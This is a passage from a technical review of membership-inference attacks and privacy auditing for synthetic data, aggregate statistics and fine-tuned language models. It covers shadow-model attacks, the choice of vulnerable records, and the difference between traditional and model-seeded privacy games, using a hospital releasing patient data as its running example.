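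A synthetic table doesn't include a probability for the target's row, so an attacker using LiRA needs another score, such as the number of matching rows. A bell curve may fit this score badly. In the rare-category case, the "out" count is always zero, so the fitted curve has no width and LiRA can't use its height.

### Why each record needs its own attack

LiRA reduces the computation needed per target by using the same shadow models for many targets. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models on random halves of a dataset, so that each record was in the training data of 128 models and absent from that of the other 128. Only the pair of curves had to be computed separately for each record.

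Attacks on tabular generators rarely share work between records in this way. The targeted queries are built from one patient's values, and the classifier learns how that patient's row changes the output. A patient with a rare diagnosis affects it differently from one with a huge bill. Shadow runs are also harder to share when the tables are small. A table of 1,000 rows drawn from 10,000 auxiliary records contains any particular record only one time in ten, whereas the attacker wants it there half the time. *The DCR Delusion* (2025), which uses an extended version of the TAPAS attack, describes building and testing that attack for every record as computationally infeasible.

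Meeus and colleagues report that attacking one record took between 1.5 and 6 hours on dedicated machines, so covering a table of 1,000 patients could take 250 days. The attack also needs a lot of data. Scassola and colleagues note that Meeus and colleagues used 75,000 records to evaluate attacks on tables of 1,000. Adding more shadow datasets does not always help much. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that going from 500 to 4,000 shadow datasets improved the TAPAS attack only slightly against differentially private generators with an ε of 10. Since auditors can test only a handful of records, an audit's result depends heavily on which ones they pick.

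An attacker can train one classifier for all records if its features describe how a record relates to the synthetic table. The attack in *MIA-EPT* (2025) trains models on the synthetic table to predict each of a record's values from its other values, and uses the errors as features, assuming that they are smaller for members. *Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning* (2026) fits only one shadow generator and labels every record in the attacker's pool by whether it was in that generator's training data. A shared classifier learns what members have in common, but it is unlikely to learn that a particular diagnosis code reveals one patient's membership, so a result near 0.5 is weak evidence that the patient is safe.

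### Where the shadow data come from

Training the shadow models depends on what the attacker knows in the linkability game, mainly the generator's exact settings and a supply of similar records. Houssiau and colleagues relax the requirement about settings. An attacker who knows the type of generator but not, for example, its privacy parameter can draw a plausible value for each shadow model. The classifier then has to rely on traces that appear across the range of settings.

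Auxiliary data are the harder problem. Photographs are easy to find, but few people outside a hospital have thousands of similar discharge records. For prediction models, Shokri and colleagues had already suggested that an attacker could use a noisy copy of the training data, generate records from population statistics, or search for records that the model classifies with high confidence. Their attack reached 90% accuracy against models from Google's service using only synthetic shadow data. But the search requires sending the model many queries, which someone who has only downloaded a table cannot do.

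Guépin and colleagues used synthetic records as the auxiliary data. They attacked 1,000-row tables that two generators had produced from two census datasets, with ten vulnerable targets per dataset and 2,000 shadow datasets. The query-based attack was right more than 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, with every source of shadow records.

| Source of the shadow records | Correct guesses |
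|---|---|
| Real records from the same population | about 77% |
| Extra rows drawn from the attacked generator itself | 65.5% |
| A second generator, fitted to the published table | 62.8% |
| Hypothetical: rows from a generator that never saw the target | 85.8% |

The third row matters most for a hospital that publishes a single table, because anyone who downloads the table can mount that attack. The test in EU data protection law is which means an attacker is reasonably likely to use, and Guépin and colleagues argue that their attack meets it better than one that needs thousands of real records. The 62.8% is an average over targets chosen because they looked vulnerable, so we can infer little from it about an ordinary patient.

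Part of the loss compared with real auxiliary data comes from what Guépin and colleagues call double counting. Suppose the patient with the unique diagnosis code was a member and the published table contains her code twice. A second generator fitted to that table gives the code a frequency of 2 in 1,000, so even the "out" rehearsals contain about two rows with the code, while the "in" rehearsals contain about three. The classifier learns that two rows mean "out", so it wrongly labels her a non-member when applied to the hospital's table, which has two. If she was not a member, the published table has no such rows and the rehearsals work as they should.

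To measure the effect, Guépin and colleagues removed it artificially. Whenever the target was a member, they gave the attacker shadow records from a twin generator, fitted to the same table with someone else in the target's place. Accuracy rose to 85.8%, higher than with real auxiliary data. They suggest that the synthetic records may represent the private data better than the auxiliary records do, which seems plausible because the shadow tables then resemble the hospital's other patients and not just patients in general. No real attacker has the twin generator, so the figure shows how much an attacker could gain by solving the problem. They also suggest deleting synthetic rows close to the target before building the shadow tables, but they did not test this and warn that it could bias the shadow data.

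### Attacking a few published counts

Many organisations publish only some totals and no individual rows. Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2026) extended the shadow-model attack to this case in *Automated Privacy Risk Estimation of Limited Fixed Aggregate Statistics*. They treated the rows of a protected US Census Bureau file of individual records as if they were confidential. From each of ten census blocks, they took a tenth of the residents, at least 454 people, as the private dataset. They then published a random selection of counts by sex, age, race and Hispanic origin, one count for every four people.

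The DeSIA attack first tries to deduce from the published counts whether the target's record is in the data. For example, if a hospital reports 31 patients over 85 and 30 women over 85, the data must include a man over 85. DeSIA automates this reasoning by treating the number of people with each possible row as an unknown whole number and turning every published count into an equation. A solver then looks for a table that satisfies all the equations. If that table contains the target's row, the solver looks for another without it, and if none exists, the target must be in the data. If the first table lacks the row, the solver looks for one that contains it, and if none exists, the target must be absent.

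When both answers remain possible, DeSIA uses shadow data. It draws 20,000 datasets from auxiliary records, half of them with the target on average, and computes the published counts for each one. The counts are already a short list of numbers, so they serve directly as features for a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of them into a probability that the target is a member. Using 20,000 datasets is practical because there is no generator to fit. In the version Mao and colleagues timed, the attack took about three minutes per target.

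The membership attack reached an AUC of 0.85 and identified 10% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Mao and colleagues compared it with attacks that reconstruct whole tables from the counts and then check whether the target is in most of them. One of these did substantially worse, and another did no better than guessing.

In most of their experiments, the secret was instead whether the target is Hispanic. They replaced that column with coin flips before computing the counts, so that the attacker could not use the fact that some neighbourhoods or age groups have more Hispanic residents. DeSIA reached an AUC of 0.75 here, compared with 0.64 for the best reconstruction attack. An attacker who used only the solver, and guessed at random whenever it could prove nothing, reached 0.63.

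Mao and colleagues also tried something close to LiRA. They fitted a bell curve to each count for each possible answer, picked the more likely answer count by count, and took a majority vote. This did substantially worse than the logistic regression, probably because the counts overlap. In the example of the patients over 85, neither 31 nor 30 reveals anything alone, but the difference between them shows that a man is there. The logistic regression can use that difference because it takes a weighted sum of the counts, while the vote considers each count separately.

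The auxiliary records in these experiments were the other nine tenths of the same block's residents, which is far better data than most outsiders would have. Mao and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on the Hispanic column with auxiliary records generated from the published counts alone. The AUC fell only from 0.75 to 0.72, and the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 0.14 to 0.10.

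## Which records are most exposed?

The hospital can attack only a few patients, so it has to choose them well. Stadler and colleagues compared five random records with five outliers in both the Texas hospital data and Adult. They used tables of 1,000 rows and three generators without differential privacy: one that draws every column independently, a Bayesian network, and CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables. Each outlier had a rare category or a number in the top 5% of its column. In the Texas data, two of the outliers had very high total charges, one had high non-covered charges, and two had an unusually high risk of death and severity of illness.

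The random records had a privacy gain close to 1, while most of the outliers had a much lower one. When the attacker used summary statistics as features, four of the five Texas outliers had an average gain below 0.8 across the three generators. One had a gain below 0.005 under CTGAN.

An outlier's exposure also depended on the generator and the attacker's features. With the same features, three of the five Texas outliers had gains below 0.3 under CTGAN, but gains of up to 0.77 when the generator drew each column independently. The most exposed record can change with the attacker's features, as it did on Adult. Stadler and colleagues conclude that a data holder can hardly predict the lowest protection that any record will get. Five outliers per dataset are too few to estimate how often exposure changes in these ways.

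*The DCR Delusion* traces one leak to the native country "Holland-Netherlands", which only one person in Adult has. When CTGAN trained on that person's record, the value appeared in 92% of the synthetic tables, and it never appeared when the record was left out. The attack reached an AUC of 0.94. A generator that copied the value's frequency of 1 in 1,000 exactly would include it in only 63% of 1,000-row tables. CTGAN trains more often on rows with rare categories to keep them from being underrepresented, which probably explains the difference.

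### Choosing targets by distance

Stadler and colleagues picked outliers by looking at one column at a time. Houssiau and colleagues chose the record with the lowest likelihood, assuming the columns are independent. Neither rule is designed to find a patient whose values are each fairly common but unique in combination.

Meeus and colleagues instead score each record x by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the data:

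$$V_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d\big(x,x_{(j)}\big),$$

where x₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th nearest record and k is 5. If every column holds categories, their distance d is simply the share of columns in which two records differ. Suppose the table has 17 such columns. A routine patient whose five nearest neighbours each differ from him in one column scores 1/17, or 0.06. A patient whose neighbours each differ from her in five columns scores 0.29. The auditor ranks all records this way, without running a generator, and attacks only those at the top.

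For numerical columns, Meeus and colleagues rescale the values to between 0 and 1 and use cosine similarity, which compares the proportions between a record's numbers and ignores their overall size. If the bill were the only numerical column, all bills would therefore count as equally similar, and the patient with the largest one would not stand out. In a test on Adult, straight-line distance selected records that were about as exposed, so an auditor can use it instead.

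Meeus and colleagues compared the selection rules by attacking ten records chosen by each rule and averaging the AUCs. They used two generators, a Bayesian network and Synthpop, which builds rows column by column with decision trees.

| Rule for choosing the targets | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, Bayesian network | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
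| Rare value in one column | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lowest likelihood | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Distance to neighbours | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

On average, choosing records by distance beat the best rival rule by 7 percentage points and random choice by 21. Its lead over the best rival on Adult with the Bayesian network was only 2 points, which means little because the AUCs of those ten records had a standard deviation of 11 points. The difference from random choice matters more. An auditor who tested ten random UK census records against the Bayesian network would have found an average AUC of 0.54, close to guessing, while ten other records in the same census averaged 0.86.

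The ranking still misses many exposed records. *The DCR Delusion* reports attacks on all 1,000 records of a private table, using the Adult dataset with a Bayesian network. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 records and at least 0.6 for 200, though a few of these may have scored high by chance. The 100 records with the highest distance scores included more exposed records than a random 100 would have, but left out a significant proportion of them. One likely reason is that the distance counts every column equally. A unique diagnosis code can expose a patient, but if the rest of her row is ordinary, it puts her only one column further from her neighbours than a common code would.

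*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) recommends calculating exposure for every record, because a preselected group can leave out someone who is worse off. The hospital does not have the resources to run a shadow-model attack on every record. If it attacks only the ten highest-ranked patients, the largest exposure it finds is a lower limit for the largest in the table. The framework also warns that "vulnerable" can refer to how likely a record is to leak or to how much harm a leak would do. A patient with HIV may suffer more than others if her record leaks, but that does not make it more likely to leak.

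### What an average leaves out

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured how far average exposure can be from the worst case. They attacked image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

In one study, researchers first ran the usual evaluation, using LiRA with 64 shadow models and a single threshold for all images. With the threshold set so that the attack mistook at most 0.1% of non-members for members, it identified about 4% of the members. The researchers then computed the rates for each image separately, using 20,000 models, about half of which had trained on any given image. Each image had its own threshold, set so that the attack wrongly answered "member" for at most 0.1% of the models that had not trained on that image. For the most exposed image, the attack correctly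 answered "member" for 99.9% of the models that had trained on it.

A true positive rate of 4% could mean that every member runs a 4% risk, or that the attack always identifies the same 4% of members and never the others. Measuring at a low false positive rate shows that the attack identifies some members confidently, but the result is still a share of the population.

Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a procedure that publishes only whether one particular person is in the data. Over an evaluation set of |D| records, any attack on it satisfies

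$$\text{TPR}\le\text{FPR}+\frac{1}{|D|}.$$

Doubling the number of other people halves the measured leak and does nothing for the person it exposes.

Averaging over only the most exposed records helps, but it still understates the exposure of the worst ones. The 500 most exposed images, 1% of the dataset, had an average true positive rate of 63%. The most exposed of these were mislabelled (e.g. people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or atypical (a boat on land).

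Few auditors have the computing power to measure a single record this precisely. To estimate a false positive rate of 0.1% for one patient, the hospital would need well over 1,000 runs without her. The 200-round tests by Meeus and colleagues include only about 100 such runs per target. Aerni and colleagues suggest approximating the worst case with less computation by inserting *canaries*, records that an auditor makes up to test for leakage. With 500 deliberately mislabelled images as canaries and only 64 models, they closely reproduced the ROC curve of the most exposed real image. Canaries should have little in common with one another. If the auditor inserts many pictures of boats on land, the model learns that boats can be on land, and the pictures are no longer unusual.

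### Ranking records from one trained model

For models that make predictions, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, estimate which records are most exposed without any shadow models. They begin with linear regression. Suppose the hospital fits one to predict bills. Write e₋ for the error on one patient's bill when her row is left out of the fit, and e for the error when it is included. A standard identity links the two:

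$$e=(1-h)\,e_{-},$$

where h is her *leverage*, a number between 0 and 1 that grows as her age, diagnosis and other predictors become more unusual. Including her row therefore lowers the squared error on her bill by

$$e_{-}^2-e^2=(2h-h^2)\,e_{-}^2\approx 2h\,e_{-}^2 .$$

LiRA relies on this gap, which is large only if the patient's predictors are unusual and the model predicts her bill badly. If the regression has five coefficients and 1,000 rows, the average leverage is 0.005. For a patient with that leverage whose bill is $1 million above the prediction, including her row only reduces the error to $995,000. If her leverage were 0.2, the error would fall to $800,000, a change that is much easier to detect. If the model already predicts a patient's bill well, the gap is close to zero even when her leverage is high. Leverage also falls as the dataset grows, so the gap for any one person shrinks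 roughly in proportion to 1/n.

The last layer of most neural networks is linear, so Dorseuil and colleagues apply similar formulas to that layer. They tested the resulting score on eight combinations of dataset and model, using LiRA with 200 shadow models to establish which records were really the most exposed. They then measured what share of the most exposed 1% were among the 5% of records with the highest scores. A random ranking would place 5% of them in that group.

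The score identified 90% of the most exposed records in a set of blood-cell images, 75% for a neural network that predicts house prices and 63% on CIFAR-10. Ranking records by the model's error alone identified 74%, 52% and 54%, respectively. The score beat the error ranking in seven of the eight settings, and computing it was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the shadow models. But it missed more than 60% of the most exposed records in five of the eight settings. It did worst, at 8%, on a sentiment classifier that had learned very little.

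*Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) proposes another ranking that takes little compute, based on how widely the model's error on each record varied during training. This works only if the developer saved those errors.

The hospital cannot directly apply either method to its synthetic table, because a generator has no single column to predict. Distance to neighbours, like leverage, measures how unusual a row is, but it has no counterpart to the error term. The hospital also cannot solve the problem by deleting the records ranked most exposed. Dorseuil and colleagues note that such deletions often expose other records, because exposure depends on the rest of the dataset.

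### Unusual text in a language model and in its output

So far, unusual records have usually been the most exposed. With language models, which records are exposed depends on what the developer releases. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on film reviews (SST-2), news articles (AG News) and sentence pairs (SNLI). They then prompted it to write synthetic text of the same kind.

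They inserted canaries into the training texts. Each canary had a probability of one half of being included, and those included appeared 12 times. Some canaries were ordinary texts from the same source, and others were odd texts with a high *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. One attacker could query the model for the probability of each canary. A second attacker saw only the synthetic text, counted how often each pair of consecutive words occurred in it, and used those counts to calculate each canary's probability. Both attackers compared their results with those from four reference models. The AUCs were as follows.

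| Data and type of canary | Attack on the model | Attack on its synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Film reviews, odd | 0.999 | 0.62 |
| News, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| News, odd | 0.996 | 0.65 |
| Sentence pairs, ordinary | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Sentence pairs, odd | 0.998 | 0.53 |

The odd canaries were the easiest to detect in the model and the hardest to detect in the synthetic text it generated. The comparison is not quite even, because the ordinary canaries were shorter for the reviews and sentence pairs. When Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues raised the canaries' perplexity, the attack on the model improved steadily. The attack on the synthetic text improved at first, then declined towards random guessing as the canaries became more like random strings.

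General patterns do not help a model predict an odd text, so the model can reduce its error on that text only by learning its details. Anyone who can query the model about the text can then detect it easily. But the publisher's prompts ask for ordinary film reviews, and the model rarely writes anything that leads into the odd passage. The sampling method makes the passage even less likely to appear, because at each step the model chose only among the most probable words that together made up 95% of the probability. A table generator with the same rule would never print a diagnosis code with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, so its output would omit the most revealing trace of a patient with a unique code. The generators that exposed outliers in Adult and the Texas data do sample rare values.

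One exception in the results fits this explanation. When the odd canaries among the sentence pairs had their own invented label, the AUC of the attack on the synthetic text rose from 0.53 to 0.77. The publisher's prompts then included that label, so the publisher was asking for text like the canaries.

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues therefore tried canaries that begin like ordinary text and end oddly. For the film reviews, with overall perplexity held constant, the AUC rose from 0.67 for entirely odd canaries to 0.76 for canaries that began with 30 ordinary words. Entirely ordinary texts reached 0.74, and with about 500 members and 500 non-members, the 0.02 difference may be chance. Very little of a canary appeared verbatim in the synthetic text. On average, about 30 of its word pairs occurred somewhere in that text if the model had trained on the canary, and 28 if it had not.

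Auditors of language models have also moved towards more natural canaries, partly for other reasons. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes canaries that resemble the training data but are unique, and recommends inserting them into the final model's training run, where random strings could do harm. *How to DP-fy Your Data* says that a test with a plausible name and address convinces regulators and users more than one with random characters.

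Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, studied real documents that occurred only once in the training data. They fine-tuned a language model on EU legislation without differential privacy and compared atypical documents with random ones, using the same non-members for both. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best attack on the synthetic text identified 50% of the atypical members and 12% of the random ones. This is consistent with the canary results because atypical legislation is still legislation, and prompts for legal text can elicit it.

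Sun and colleagues also tested whether a data holder could predict which documents would leak, using five properties such as length, atypicality and the number of near-duplicates. None was a reliable predictor in 210 tests, and they concluded that such screening is infeasible. That conclusion is too strong, because their groups of 16 to 71 documents were too small to detect any correlation weaker than about 0.33 to 0.5. Their comparison also shows that atypical documents can be much more exposed as a group. Their finding that the documents exposed by one generator were often not those exposed by another is better supported, and it agrees with what Stadler and colleagues found for tables.

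## Does the estimate describe this release or an average one?

A patient's exposure depends on who else is in the table, since a rare diagnosis makes her easier to identify when nobody else shares it. The linkability game places her record among 999 new ones in every round, so its result describes her exposure across many possible tables, almost none of which the hospital held.

Krčo and colleagues call this kind of experiment the *traditional game* and argue that it misleads a data holder who is about to publish one particular release. Their alternative, the *model-seeded game*, uses the hospital's real table in every round and changes only the random seed, the number that determines the generator's random draws. An earlier version of the paper, by Guépin, Krčo and colleagues (2024), calls the two designs the "average" and "specific" setups.

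### The same patient in two tables

Take again the generator that draws every cell independently, a private table of 1,000 rows, and an attack that answers "member" whenever the target's rare diagnosis code appears in the synthetic table. If nobody else in the private table has the code, the advantage is 0.63. If one other patient has it, the code's frequency is 2 in 1,000 with the target and 1 in 1,000 without her, so

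$$\text{TPR}=1-0.998^{1000}\approx 0.86,\qquad \text{FPR}=1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63,$$

and the advantage falls to 0.23. Now suppose the traditional game draws both kinds of table equally often.

| Private table | TPR | FPR | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else has the code | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| One other patient has it | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Traditional game, half of each | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

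The figure of 0.43 is wrong for both tables. The hospital can check its own records to see which table it has. If nobody else has the code, 0.43 understates the patient's exposure by about a third, and if one other patient has it, 0.43 is nearly double the correct figure.

### What each game converges to

In the experiments of Krčo and colleagues, each round of the model-seeded game starts from the actual private table, which contains the target. The challenger flips a coin and, on tails, replaces the target with a random record from outside the table. The rest of the round follows the linkability game, with a fresh seed for the generator, and the attacker knows no more than in that game. Ye and colleagues describe this variant of the privacy game, and auditors had already used it, but only for attackers who know every other record. As far as Krčo and colleagues know, they were the first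 to use it to evaluate an attacker with realistic knowledge.

Their convergence result concerns a fixed attack with a fixed cut. Write α for the attack's true false positive rate on this particular table, and α̂ for the rate measured over N runs without the target. For any small probability ρ,

$$|\hat\alpha-\alpha|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least 1 − ρ, and the same holds for the rate at which the attack misses members. With 500 runs and ρ = 0.05, the measured rate is within about 0.06 of the true one. Halving that margin takes four times as many runs.

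The same inequality holds for the traditional game, but it is centred on the average of α over all the tables the challenger might draw, and the measured rates converge to that average. More rounds therefore make the 0.43 in the example more precise without moving it towards 0.63 or 0.23.

Krčo and colleagues call the limit the "differential privacy distinguisher" risk, but the result is weaker than that name suggests. The inequality holds for whatever attack the auditor uses, including a poor one, and it covers only one table. The closest formal counterpart is in *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017), which defines ε for one fixed dataset and one fixed record. The largest such value over all datasets and records is the ordinary ε.

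The model-seeded game also requires fewer releases when a hospital wants to test many patients. The rounds in which the target stays in the table all use the same table, whoever the target is, so the hospital can generate those 500 releases once and reuse them for every patient. In the traditional game, it has to generate a separate set for each patient.

### How far apart the two estimates are

Krčo and colleagues compared the games on private tables of 1,000 records from Adult and the UK census, using Synthpop and a Bayesian network (BayNet) as generators. For each target, they trained the query-based attack on 1,000 shadow releases and tested it on 1,000 more, half of them with the target. They called a record high-risk if the attack's AUC was above 0.8, and defined the *miss rate* as the share of records that are high-risk in the model-seeded game but not in the traditional one. They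 also reported the root mean squared difference between the two AUCs.

| Data and generator | Miss rate | Typical difference in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, Synthpop | 94% | 0.07 |
| Adult, BayNet | 73% | 0.05 |
| UK census, Synthpop | 94% | 0.11 |
| UK census, BayNet | 75% | 0.04 |

The last miss rate was 67% in the 2024 version, which tested only 100 randomly chosen census records. Probably few of those were high-risk against BayNet, so the figure may be based on a handful of people.

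The differences between the two games are too large to be chance. When Guépin, Krčo and colleagues repeated full evaluations with 1,000 test releases, a record's AUC typically changed by about 0.01. On Adult with Synthpop, the two games' AUCs differed by more than 0.1 for 15% of the records, and by as much as 0.26. Krčo and colleagues tested one Adult record in 15 randomly drawn tables. Its model-seeded AUC ranged from about 0.5 to about 0.8, while its AUC in the traditional game was 0.62.

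Still, the 94% miss rate can make the disagreement between the games seem larger than the typical difference of 0.07. A record counts as a miss even if its AUC is 0.81 in the game for the actual table and 0.79 in the traditional game. The rate also excludes patients whom the traditional game flags as high-risk but who are safe in the hospital's actual table.

This pattern arises because the traditional game averages each record over many tables, which pulls extreme values towards the middle and leaves few records above 0.8. For 500 random Adult records with Synthpop, the mean AUC was 0.601 in the model-seeded game and 0.600 in the traditional one, so the traditional game was right on average. But the standard deviation across records was 0.092 in the model-seeded game and only 0.060 in the traditional one. A hospital could use either game to estimate how exposed its patients are on average.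 If it is looking for its most exposed patients, as the previous section recommends, it would overlook most of them with the traditional game.

The traditional estimate still gives some information about the ranking. In the 2024 version, the two AUCs had a correlation of 0.65 on Adult with Synthpop, and between 0.80 and 0.85 in the other three settings. This suggests that one could save computation by using past traditional results, or distance to neighbours, to shortlist patients, and running the model-seeded game only on the shortlist. This would miss patients who are ordinary in most tables but unusual in this one.

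Krčo and colleagues varied the table size from 200 to 10,000 for 20 Adult records and found that the gap shrank as the table grew but was still noticeable at 10,000. The rare-code example shows why. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the code, and the attack counts the synthetic rows with the code and uses the best possible cut. A private table of 1,000 contains one other such person on average, and often none or two. The advantage is 0.63 with none, 0.33 with one and 0.25 with two. A table of 10,000 contains about ten others, give or take three, and the advantage is 0.15 with seven and 0.11 with thirteen. In the larger table, the number of others with the code varies less relative to its average, and the target is much less exposed across that range.

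Size does not explain everything, though. Guépin, Krčo and colleagues used LiRA to run the same comparison on predictive models. An image classifier trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images had a miss rate of 40%. A small neural network trained on 2,000 Adult records had a miss rate of 100%, although its typical difference in AUC was only 0.05.

All these results come from one research group. *The DCR Delusion* later used the model-seeded game on three generators and three datasets, again with 1,000 test releases per record, but it shares authors with *Lost in the Averages* and did not run the traditional game for comparison. Its count of 54 highly exposed records among 1,000 describes one particular Adult table, and a different thousand people would give a different list. No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared by December 2026. The arithmetic behind the argument does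 not depend on replication, but the size of the gap still needs to be measured on other data and generators.

### An attacker who knows the other patients

So far the attacker has not known who else is in the table, which limits what she can conclude. Suppose the rare code appears in the published table, and she thinks it equally likely that one other patient has it or that nobody else does. The code appears in 75% of releases that include the target and 32% of those that don't, so if she starts from even odds, she is 70% sure that the target was a member. If she learns that nobody else in the hospital has the code, she is certain.

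Guépin, Krčo and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps an attacker. They gave her the whole private table but not whether the target was in it, so she could train shadow models on that exact table with and without the target. They ran this attack on 500 Adult records with Synthpop.

| Mean AUC | Attacker with auxiliary data | Attacker who knows the other records |
|---|---|---|
| Model-seeded game | 0.601 | 0.792 |
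| Traditional game | 0.600 | 0.636 |

The attacker's knowledge raised the AUC greatly when the table was fixed, but very little when the table changed every round. Guépin, Krčo and colleagues conclude that the traditional game does not show the danger from informed attackers.

The comparison is less even than it looks in the table. In the traditional game, the attacker had all the tables used in the evaluation, but she trained a single classifier that had to work on hundreds of different tables. If the challenger told her in each round which 999 records were in play, and she trained a new classifier for them, she should do about as well on average as in the model-seeded game, though with a thousand times as much computation. So 0.636 is low both because the tables were redrawn and because she trained only one classifier for all of them. The rise from 0.601 to 0.792 does not have this problem,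 and it is the more useful result for the hospital.

Guépin, Krčo and colleagues concede that an attacker with that much knowledge may be unrealistic in general, but point out that a real attacker could have some of it. She might know a particular group of patients well, or learn about the private table from the synthetic one.

### When the average is the right quantity

Krčo and colleagues write that the traditional game gives a misleading estimate and that data holders should prefer the model-seeded game for datasets of every size. That is right for a hospital about to release a finished table, but it does not make the traditional estimate wrong. Ye and colleagues were more careful in 2021, when they argued that games holding different things fixed measure different kinds of real leakage.

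A hospital choosing software for next year's release needs the average over possible tables, because it does not yet know who its patients will be. A patient whom the hospital asks for consent in January, before the table exists, also needs the average. If she is equally likely to be the only patient with her code or one of two, an advantage of 0.43 is the correct forecast. Houssiau and colleagues designed their toolbox partly for comparing generators. They define an attack's success for one specific private dataset, but the toolbox draws many datasets to reflect what the attacker doesn't know.

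Only the data holder can run rounds on the real table, so an outside researcher often has to use a traditional estimate. Published comparisons of generators, such as those by Stadler and colleagues, and the tests of selection rules by Meeus and colleagues therefore report traditional estimates. A hospital can use these to decide which generators to avoid and what sort of record to worry about, but not to determine how exposed a given patient is in its own table.

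### Procedures without randomness

The model-seeded game needs a generator that makes random draws. Suppose the hospital publishes the exact total of its bills, as in the earlier example, where the target's bill is $2 million and the total of the others has a standard deviation of about $2 million. With a fixed table there are only two possible releases, one with her bill and one without, and every run repeats one of them. (The random substitute changes the second total slightly, by the size of an ordinary bill.)

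The attacker can answer "member" if the total is more than $1 million above what she expects the other 999 patients to owe. If those patients owe within $1 million of the expected amount, she is right whether or not the target is in the table, and her advantage is 1. If they owe more than that range, she always answers "member", and if they owe less, she always answers "non-member", so her advantage is 0. With a bell curve, the amount they owe falls within the range for 38% of tables, which gives the advantage of 0.38 in the traditional game. For a procedure without randomness, the traditional advantage is therefore the share of tables on which the attack works, and the model-seeded game only shows whether the hospital's table is one of them. Guépin, Krčo and colleagues acknowledge that without a second source of randomness their result would be a yes or a no.

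In every fixed table, the total with her bill is higher than the total without it, so the model-seeded AUC is 1 for all tables, including those where the attacker's cut fails. The traditional AUC is 0.76. The attacker can't reliably place a cut between the two totals without knowing what the other patients owe, so a model-seeded AUC can reflect a separation that the attacker is unable to use. The effect seems to have been small for Synthpop, where the two games gave almost the same mean AUC, but it could be large for a hospital that publishes exact statistics.

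Such a hospital relies entirely on the attacker's ignorance. *Empirical Differential Privacy* (2019) tries to measure that protection by treating the database as random and estimating how well other people's unknown values hide one person's contribution to a query without noise. According to *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022), assumptions about what an attacker knows are "very brittle", because a later release of information can invalidate them. If, a year later, an insurer publishes the total for all but one of the same patients, subtracting it from the hospital's total gives the missing bill. The traditional advantage of 0.38 was a fair estimate on the day of publication, but it then no longer describes the risk to that patient. Noise added by the hospital keeps its effect whatever the attacker learns about the other patients.

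### When the table contains everybody

Redrawing the dataset also assumes a wider population to draw from. Snoke (2026), in *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?*, points out that this assumption fails for a census or a national health register. Membership in such data is often public knowledge and rarely sensitive, so a membership attack measures something that nobody needs to hide. Some methods also compare people in the data with people held back from it, which is impossible when the data cover the full population. Snoke concludes that policymakers will have to decide explicitly which inferences are acceptable.

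The traditional game cannot be played on data that covers a whole population unless the data holder treats a smaller sample as if it were the release. Snoke warns that a generator fitted to a sample may not serve users who wanted the whole population. The model-seeded game can still be played. It needs an outsider only because the experiments swap the target for someone else, and under add/remove adjacency the challenger can delete the target's row instead. Comparing releases with and without that row is still meaningful when everyone knows the target is in the register, because it shows how much the row contributes to the release. If the target's membership is public, the secret should be one of her values, like the Hispanic column in the experiments of Mao and colleagues.

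One of Snoke's concerns remains, because neither game directly measures how much a release reveals about who is unique in the population. If a register has exactly one 90-year-old with a certain disease, that person is unique in the country, whereas someone who is unique in a sample may have a match outside it. A faithful synthetic register therefore reveals more about who is unique than a synthetic sample does.

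### The one table that goes out

Even the model-seeded game averages over the generator's random draws, but the hospital will publish only one synthetic table. In the rare-code example where no other patient has the code, the advantage of 0.63 is correct before the generator runs. Afterwards, an attacker who knows that nobody else has the code is certain that the target was a member if the code appears in the table, and only 27% sure of it if the code is missing.

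*Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* (2021) defines an *ex-post* privacy loss for a fixed dataset, person and actual output. It describes how confidently an attacker could infer from that output whether the person was in the data. If a hospital computed something similar for each synthetic table and discarded those that exposed a patient, the discarding would be part of the release procedure, and a fair test would have to include it in every round.

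A more specific estimate also reveals more about the data. Suppose the hospital tells the patient with the rare code how exposed she is. If her advantage is 0.63, she can infer that nobody else in the table has her diagnosis, and if it is 0.23, that exactly one other person does. *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* describes a similar leak in a mechanism designed to protect a quantity computed from the data. Someone outside the dataset who knows the output and her own ex-post loss can work out the protected quantity. The traditional figure of 0.43 does not leak this kind of information, provided the hospital computes it from outside records, because it depends only on how common the code is in the wider population.

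## How does an attack's success become a lower bound on epsilon?

Advantage and AUC measure how well an attack did. If the hospital's generator came with a stated ε, the hospital can also use the same runs of the privacy game to check that ε. A given ε limits how often any attack can be right, so an auditor can count the attack's errors and calculate the smallest ε that would allow so few, called the empirical epsilon.

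### The limits that epsilon sets on every attack

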